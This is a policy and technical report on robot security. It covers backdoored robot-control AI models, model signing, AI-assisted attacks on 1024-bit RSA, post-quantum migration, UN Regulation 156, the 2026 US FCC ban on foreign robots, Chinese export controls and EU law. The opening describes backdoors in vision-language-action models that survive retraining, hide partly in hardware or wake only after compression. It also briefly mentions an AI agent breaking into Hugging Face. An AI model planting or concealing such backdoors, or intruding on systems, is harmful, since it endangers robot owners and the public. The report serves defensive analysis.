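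BadVLA, from 2025, put a back door into models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The attack succeeded almost every time the trigger was present and barely affected the robot's normal work. The back door also survived further training, so a robot maker that adapts somebody else's model cannot count on that training to remove one.

The maker can sign its models and record where each one came from. Since 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation has offered a free tool for signing models. A signature from the original developer shows that nobody changed the weights on the way to the maker, but it cannot show that the developer or the training data can be trusted.

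Smith and Ingram also advise organizations to scan models for back doors and test them in isolation before use. A maker could run the old and new models on the same recorded scenes and examine every case where the resulting movements differ. This comparison should reveal crude tampering and many honest mistakes, but a tester is unlikely to find an unknown trigger. The comparison would also miss HAMLOCK, in which half of the back door is in the chip.

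Makers usually compress a model to fit on a robot's computer, and researchers have built back doors that stay inactive until the model is compressed. Testers should therefore examine the compressed file that the robot will run, and the maker should sign that file.

### When the cryptography gets old

All these checks depend on signatures that outsiders cannot forge. A bus or robot built in 2026 may still be working in 2041, when its signature algorithm may no longer be secure. Many machines use RSA, in which the public key contains a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who can factor that number into its two primes can calculate the secret key.

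In November 2026 Google DeepMind published two results about 1024-bit RSA, an old key size that some devices still use. AI agents did much of the work together with human cryptographers. *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (Antipov, 2026) describes both results.

The first result concerns forging a signature without finding the secret key. Schneier, in *New Attack Against RSA*, explains that the method dates from 2007 and that an earlier team used it to forge a 1024-bit signature with 1,380 core-years of computing, where a core-year is one processor core working for a year. DeepMind's agents needed 391 core-years, mostly because they wrote faster code. Their computation took 3.2 days, compared with five months for the earlier team's.

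The attacker first has to get the signing device to sign about 4 billion chosen numbers. This would take about 46 days if the device answers 1,000 requests per second, and 127 years if it answers one per second. Limiting the number of signatures is therefore a good defense. The attack in this form also fails if the device calculates the hash itself, because the attacker then cannot choose the number it signs.

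DeepMind's other paper describes a cheaper way to factor many 1024-bit keys. After a preparation that costs about as much as breaking one key, each further key would cost about 30 times less. Nobody has done this yet. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates that breaking one 1024-bit key costs about $30 million. If both estimates are right, breaking 100 keys would cost $130 million instead of $3 billion. Giving every robot in a fleet its own key protects the fleet only if each key is expensive to break.

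Neither result threatens the 2048-bit keys that are now more common, as Kovacs (2026) notes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*. Future quantum computers do threaten them, and Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that the estimated size of the machine required fell from a million quantum bits to 10,000 in about a year.

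On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that unreleased models at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not say which algorithms are affected, so a robot maker cannot tell whether its own keys are safe. They saw no immediate threat to the public and plan to move their own systems to newer algorithms in the first half of 2027. Associated Press' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses* (2026) adds that the US National Security Agency has been urging companies to replace outdated systems before anyone can exploit them.

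The replacements are called post-quantum algorithms because they are designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST published the first standards for them in 2024, and governments have set deadlines for adopting them that run to 2035, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But new algorithms can have weaknesses too. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that no working system was using yet. The newly found weaknesses do not affect NIST's standards.

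Since nobody knows which signature algorithms will last, a long-lived machine needs a way to replace them. Uptane allows this because its metadata can name the algorithm for each key. The maker can use the old root keys to sign a new root list whose keys use a new algorithm. A root role could also require signatures made with two different algorithms, so that an attacker would have to break both. Requiring three keys does not give this protection if they all use the same algorithm.

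The maker has to switch algorithms before the old one fails. Once it fails, an attacker could forge the old root signatures and send the robots a false list of keys. A robot that was in storage during the change would still trust the old keys, so a technician should update it by hand before it goes online.

Secure boot is harder to change, because its first program and keys are permanent. The chip's designers have to include a second algorithm from the start, along with unused fuses for its key. Small motor controllers can also have too little memory for the new signatures. A signature in ML-DSA-65, one of NIST's new standards, is 3,309 bytes, compared with 256 for 2048-bit RSA.

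### Who uses Uptane, and UN Regulation 156

Several suppliers have built products on Uptane, including Airbiquity, which provides update services to carmakers, and Toradex, whose Torizon platform updates industrial devices. Carmakers rarely publish how they sign their updates, so it is hard to say how many vehicles use Uptane. Cost is probably one obstacle to adoption, since the Uptane standard mentions that carmakers may be unwilling to pay for expensive security or hardware.

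Carmakers in many countries have to follow UN Regulation 156, which has been in force since January 2021. The European Union has applied it to new types of vehicle since July 2022 and to all new vehicles since July 2024. A maker needs a certificate, valid for three years, for its whole update process. To get one, it has to show that it protects updates from tampering, checks whether they are compatible with the vehicle, and keeps records of which software each vehicle should have. It also has to determine whether an update affects anything the authorities approved when they allowed the vehicle on the road.

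The regulation does not prescribe Uptane, a second repository or a minimum number of signatures, so a maker with a single well-guarded key can probably pass. That flexibility lets makers adopt better designs without waiting for a new regulation, but a buyer can learn little from a certificate about what would happen after a key is stolen. The United States has not adopted the regulation, which does not cover walking robots in any country. A hospital or warehouse that wants its robots to survive a stolen key would need to ask the maker how many keys there are and who holds them, and put the answer in the contract.

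## The US ban on new foreign-made robots

On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates communications equipment in the United States, barred new models of most foreign-made mobile robots from the American market. This rule depends on where a robot is made, whereas UN Regulation 156 sets requirements for carmakers' updates wherever they build their cars.

### How the Covered List works

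A company needs the FCC's authorization to import, advertise or sell most electronic devices in the United States. Under a 2019 law, the FCC keeps the Covered List, a list of equipment that national security agencies consider an unacceptable risk. Nothing on the list can get a new authorization. According to an FCC fact sheet (2026), the commission cannot add anything to the list on its own initiative and has to carry out the agencies' decisions.

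The FCC's list began in March 2021 with five Chinese companies, including Huawei and ZTE. Since December 2025 the FCC has also added whole categories of foreign products, starting with drones, followed by home routers in March 2026 and robots and power inverters in July. These categories apply regardless of the maker's nationality, so the ban covers robots built in Germany as well as those built in China.

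A power inverter converts the direct current from solar panels or batteries into the alternating current of the grid. The agencies warned that foreign firms could switch off internet-connected inverters. On 20 August the FCC limited this entry to inverters that work in parallel with the public grid, according to Crowell & Moring's *FCC Clarifies Covered List for Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026). The FCC also exempted inverters that qualify for a US manufacturing tax credit.

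### Which robots the ban covers

According to *FCC Updates Covered List to Include Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices* (Allen, Egan and colleagues, 2026), a covered robot moves on the ground, works at a distance from its operator and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. It also has a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits per second, and software that controls its movement, perception or data collection.

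The definition includes humanoids, robot dogs and delivery robots. It also includes robot vacuums and lawn mowers if they are heavy enough, according to K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026). The definition excludes cars, trains, drones, medical devices and factory robots that stay in one place.

A robot is "foreign-produced" unless it is made in the United States and American components account for more than 65% of its total component cost. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) notes that parts from allied countries count as foreign, and that it does not matter where the robot was designed.

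The ban has several exemptions:

- Companies can keep importing and selling models that the FCC authorized before 28 July 2026, and owners can keep using them.
- The ban does not affect sales to federal agencies, although other purchasing rules may still stop an agency from buying a particular robot.
- Developers can import small batches of prototypes for testing. K&L Gates report that the FCC has proposed cutting the limit for foreign robots from 4,000 units to 40.
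- The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, can grant a "Conditional Approval" for a model or a class of robots. Makers have to apply by 1 January 2028.

An applicant for approval must disclose its owners, a detailed parts list, the origin of its firmware and who is responsible for updates. It must also submit a plan to manufacture in the United States and report its progress every quarter. K&L Gates sees the process as more about manufacturing commitments than a technical security audit. Allen and colleagues wrote in August that the Pentagon had not yet approved any robots, though it had approved 17 applications for routers within three months.

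### The risks and the evidence for them

The ban rests on a National Security Determination that a group of agencies convened by the White House sent to the FCC on 27 July. According to the determination, as quoted in the FCC's public notice (2026), foreign robots collect data that could help someone spy on Americans, and an attacker could "remotely commandeer the robots". The agencies also warned that relying on foreign robots creates a supply-chain weakness that could disrupt the economy and national security, and that dependence on insecure over-the-air updates is a further danger.

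As evidence, the agencies cite the hidden tunnel in Unitree's Go1, the UniPwn attack and a flaw from early 2026 that exposed the cameras, microphones and maps of thousands of household robots. Paganini (2026) notes in *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks* that the agencies do not name any confirmed attack campaign against robots in use.

Only the Go1 tunnel looks deliberate. The other two incidents look like carelessness, which could happen at a maker in any country. The fear that China's government might order a company to misuse its robots is reasonable, but these incidents are weak evidence for it.

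### The waiver for software updates

Since December 2025, FCC rules have barred companies from using the normal procedure for minor changes, including security updates, to equipment on the Covered List, even if the FCC authorized the equipment earlier. Without an exception, the listing would have made existing robots less secure by stopping makers from patching those already in American homes and warehouses.

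The FCC therefore suspended this rule for robots and inverters on the day it listed them. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) allows software and firmware updates that "mitigate harm to U.S. consumers" until at least 1 January 2029. The FCC takes this to include every update that keeps a device working. The waiver applies only to models the FCC authorized before 28 July 2026.

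Owners of foreign drones had to wait longer for a waiver, which the FCC issued 30 days after it listed drones on 22 December 2025. The waiver was due to end in January 2027, but in May the FCC extended it by two years. Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* reports that people had become concerned that millions of devices could go without basic security patches.

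On 1 September, five weeks after the ban, Unitree released the firmware meant to block Laflamme's Bluetooth attack on the G1. Without the waiver for robots, Unitree probably could not have lawfully sent this update to robots in the United States.

But Unitree could use the same channel to send an update that spies on the owner or stops the robot, and the waiver does not require anyone to inspect updates for hidden functions. The FCC had to choose between letting makers send updates and leaving known flaws unfixed. It probably chose correctly, since there is much better evidence of flaws that strangers can exploit than of makers attacking their customers. An owner can reduce the remaining risk by holding updates back for inspection, as Ruter plans to do with its buses.

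The waiver permits updates but does not require makers to provide them, and a company that can't sell new models in the United States has less reason to support old ones there. If someone buys an authorized robot in July 2028, the waiver will cover its updates for only about six months, unless the FCC extends it again.

Sidley adds that hardware changes fall outside the waiver. Some of the best fixes for Unitree's flaws need new hardware, such as a chip that protects each robot's own key or a separate controller that limits force. A maker that added such hardware would probably need the Pentagon's approval to sell the improved robot, but could keep selling the old one.

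### AI and the need for patches

Cutting off updates in 2029 would be more dangerous than it would have been a few years ago, because AI systems are getting better at finding and exploiting flaws. In 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, and AI models found weaknesses in internet cryptography. Experts have examined that kind of cryptography for years, so the firmware of a robot vacuum is probably a much easier target.

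A simple formula gives the number of known but unrepaired flaws in a robot at a typical moment:

average open flaws = flaws found per year × average repair time in years

Suppose researchers find two serious flaws a year in a certain robot, and the maker takes 60 days to repair each one. The robot then has about 0.33 open flaws on average, so it has none most of the time. If AI raises the number found to ten a year, the average rises to 1.6. To get back to 0.33, the maker would have to repair each flaw in 12 days. If updates stop altogether, the robot will have 30 open flaws after three years at that rate.

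These numbers are invented, and a robot has a finite number of flaws. Makers can also use AI to search their software for flaws before they release it. AI may therefore make a well-supported robot safer over time, while a robot without updates gradually becomes easier to attack.

A patch can help attackers, because they can compare the old and new software to find out what the maker fixed. AI makes this comparison faster. Releasing a patch therefore puts robots that receive it late, or never, in more danger than before.

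### China's reply and its own export controls

China's foreign ministry "firmly opposed" the ban, according to CNA's *China accuses US of suppression over humanoid robot ban* (2026). Dao Insights' *US blocks new foreign-made humanoid robots* reports that the commerce ministry called the ban protectionism, asked Washington to withdraw it and said China would take steps to protect its companies. China has a lot to lose. CBS News' *Humanoid robot imports banned as U.S. targets Chinese products* (2026) puts its share of the global humanoid market at roughly 85%.

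The charge of protectionism has some basis. The ban shuts out a well-protected new robot from Germany but not a badly protected one from Texas, and applicants for an exemption have to promise investment in American factories. However, the agencies named dependence on foreign suppliers as one of the risks, and domestic factories do reduce it.

The ban will also affect American companies. Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026) notes that US software developers rely heavily on Chinese robots to develop AI for physical machines. They can still buy robot models that the FCC has already authorized, but these will gradually fall behind the robots available to competitors abroad.

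On 30 November China announced that exporters will need a license for some legged robots from 29 December 2026. The commerce ministry's stated reason is that armies can use them for reconnaissance and bomb disposal, according to Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026). A robot dog needs a license if it reaches any one of seven thresholds, which include a weight of 80 kg with its battery, a top speed of 20 km/h and a jump of 60 cm.

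The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *商务部 海关总署公布对部分腿式机器人相关物项实施出口管制的决定* (2026) exempts robots with one or two legs from its export controls unless they can be joined together into a controlled machine. It controls powerful joints only if they are specially designed for the controlled robots, so a joint made for a humanoid seems to be exempt too. Some news coverage, however, presented the controls as a restriction on humanoids.

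The rules on software and know-how are much broader. They apply to every type of legged robot and cover operating systems, simulation tools, systems for training AI models, and designs for hands, sensors and navigation (Stan, 2026, *China robot export controls reach legged robots, joints and AI tools*).

The announcement does not mention updates for robots that are already abroad. If Chinese officials treat a new version of a robot's operating system as an export of software, Unitree may need a license to send an American customer a patch that the FCC allows. If a worm were spreading, a delay of several weeks could let it infect more robots.

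Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *China to require export licences for big legged robots* (2026) relays Ars Technica's suggestion that the controls may be a response to American measures, though Beijing has not said so. Whatever their motive, the controls are evidence for the American concern about supply chains, because a government that can refuse licenses for software can later extend the requirement to humanoid joints, which would be expensive for foreign makers to replace. Morgan Stanley researchers estimated that the actuators for one humanoid cost about $22,000 from China in 2025 and $58,000 on average elsewhere.

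### What the ban does against each route of attack

| Who attacks | What the ban changes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Thief or passer-by | Nothing | Unlocked debug ports on any robot |
| Remote intruder | Keeps out new foreign models that have flaws | Flaws in American robots and older imports |
| Insider at the maker | Fewer new robots depend on staff at foreign factories | Insiders at American companies |
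| Supplier | American parts must make up most of the component cost | Foreign chips, joints and AI models |
| Foreign maker | Fewer new robots under its control | Updates for robots already sold and for authorized models |
| Foreign state | Less leverage over future fleets | Pressure on suppliers and on makers of existing robots |

The ban is most useful against a foreign maker or government that might one day misuse its control over a large fleet. The fewer foreign-made robots hospitals, warehouses and police forces buy, the less damage a hostile update could do. But this benefit will come slowly, and the number of Chinese robots in the United States can keep growing, because importers may still bring in authorized models.

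Building a robot in the United States does not make it secure. The Vision 60 robot dog, with its unprotected emergency stop, and the Jeep that hackers stopped in 2015 both came from American brands. If the ban reduces competition, domestic makers may feel less pressure to improve.

The rule on components is based on what parts cost rather than what they can do. Suppose an American company builds a humanoid with $22,000 worth of Chinese actuators and otherwise only American parts. The robot counts as domestic if the American parts cost more than about $41,000, which is just over 65% of the $63,000 total. From 2029 they would have to cost more than $66,000. In either case, every joint could contain Chinese firmware, which controls the robot's force. A $5 radio chip, which might give an intruder a way in, hardly affects the calculation.

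On 22 July the FCC adopted a separate rule against data-processing components from companies named on the Covered List. This would keep a Huawei chip, for instance, out of newly authorized devices. It does not affect a joint from Unitree, because the list bans robots by place of production and does not name Unitree.

### Two European laws based on design

The European Union's two main product laws in this area do not ban robots by country of origin. The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most products that contain software and can connect to a network or another device. Since 11 September 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The Act's main requirements are due to apply from 11 December 2027.

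A maker will then have to sell products without known exploitable flaws, protect them from unauthorized access and provide free security updates. It must support a product for at least five years, unless people normally use it for less time. Where technically possible, it must keep security updates separate from updates that add functions. This would help an operator who wants a quick repair but distrusts the maker's other updates. Users must be able to switch off or postpone automatic updates.

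The act requires makers to have a process for receiving reports of flaws and to fix the flaws without delay. Authorities can fine a company that breaks the main requirements up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act would have given Unitree strong reasons to keep answering Makris and Finisterre, who say the company stopped replying to their messages about UniPwn in 2025.

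The Machinery Regulation, due to apply from 20 January 2027, deals with physical safety. Connecting another device to a machine must not create a hazard, and the maker must protect safety-related software from accidental or deliberate corruption. The machine must show which software it needs to operate safely and keep evidence of any interference with it. It must also record each new version of its safety software and keep the record for five years. After an accident, an investigator could therefore see whether somebody had changed the force limits.

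The FCC's exemption covers a whole model, so a factory can keep building an authorized robot for years. The Cyber Resilience Act, by contrast, applies to each individual product placed on the market, so a robot built in 2028 has to comply even if its design dates from 2024. Robots sold before the deadline are exempt from most of the requirements unless they are substantially modified.

The European laws protect least against threats from a robot's own maker, which the American ban addresses best. The Machinery Regulation requires protection against malicious attempts by "third parties", which does not clearly include the maker. The Cyber Resilience Act requires secure updates, but the maker keeps the signing keys. A company could meet every requirement and later, on its government's orders, send a signed update that stops its robots. Makers of most products can also assess their own compliance,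 so the laws' effect depends heavily on how often authorities check.

### Judging by origin or by design

The best argument for judging robots by origin is that tests can't show what a maker will do later, since an update can replace software that has passed inspection. It may therefore be sensible to refuse a robot from a country whose government can compel the maker to cooperate, however well the robot performs in tests. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) made a related argument in a letter about Unitree, alleging ties to institutions connected with China's army.

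A robot's origin is also easier to check than its design. An official can verify invoices and visit a factory in a few days, while a laboratory could need months to examine the robot's chips, firmware and AI models properly.

Judging robots by their design protects better against the attacks that researchers have demonstrated. It covers American-made robots too, and it rewards foreign makers for giving each robot its own key or adding a force limiter. Under the US ban, a foreign maker gains little from these improvements unless it also moves its factory or persuades the Pentagon to approve its robot.

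The disagreement is partly about which attackers to guard against. A city worried about criminals can use robots from any country if they are well designed, but an army worried about a foreign government also needs to know who can send its robots updates.

Even for the army's purpose, the place of manufacture is a crude test. The FCC's rule would not treat robots as foreign if a Chinese company assembled them in Ohio from mostly American parts and controlled their updates from Hangzhou, whereas an American company that builds its robots in Mexico would need the Pentagon's approval. The US Commerce Department's rule on connected cars addresses the real concern more directly because it is based on links to China or Russia. According to Sidley, that rule's bans start with the 2027 model year for software and the 2030 model year for connectivity hardware, which gives carmakers time to find other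 suppliers.

Regulators could also reduce the maker's power with design rules that require the operator's consent for every update, a force limiter that no remote command can change, or a second signature from an organization outside the maker's control. The Pentagon already asks applicants who is responsible for their software updates. It could approve a foreign robot on the condition that an independent American laboratory examines and signs each update before the robot accepts it. This would probably protect owners better than moving final assembly to the United States, but it would not help if China stopped exporting robot joints.
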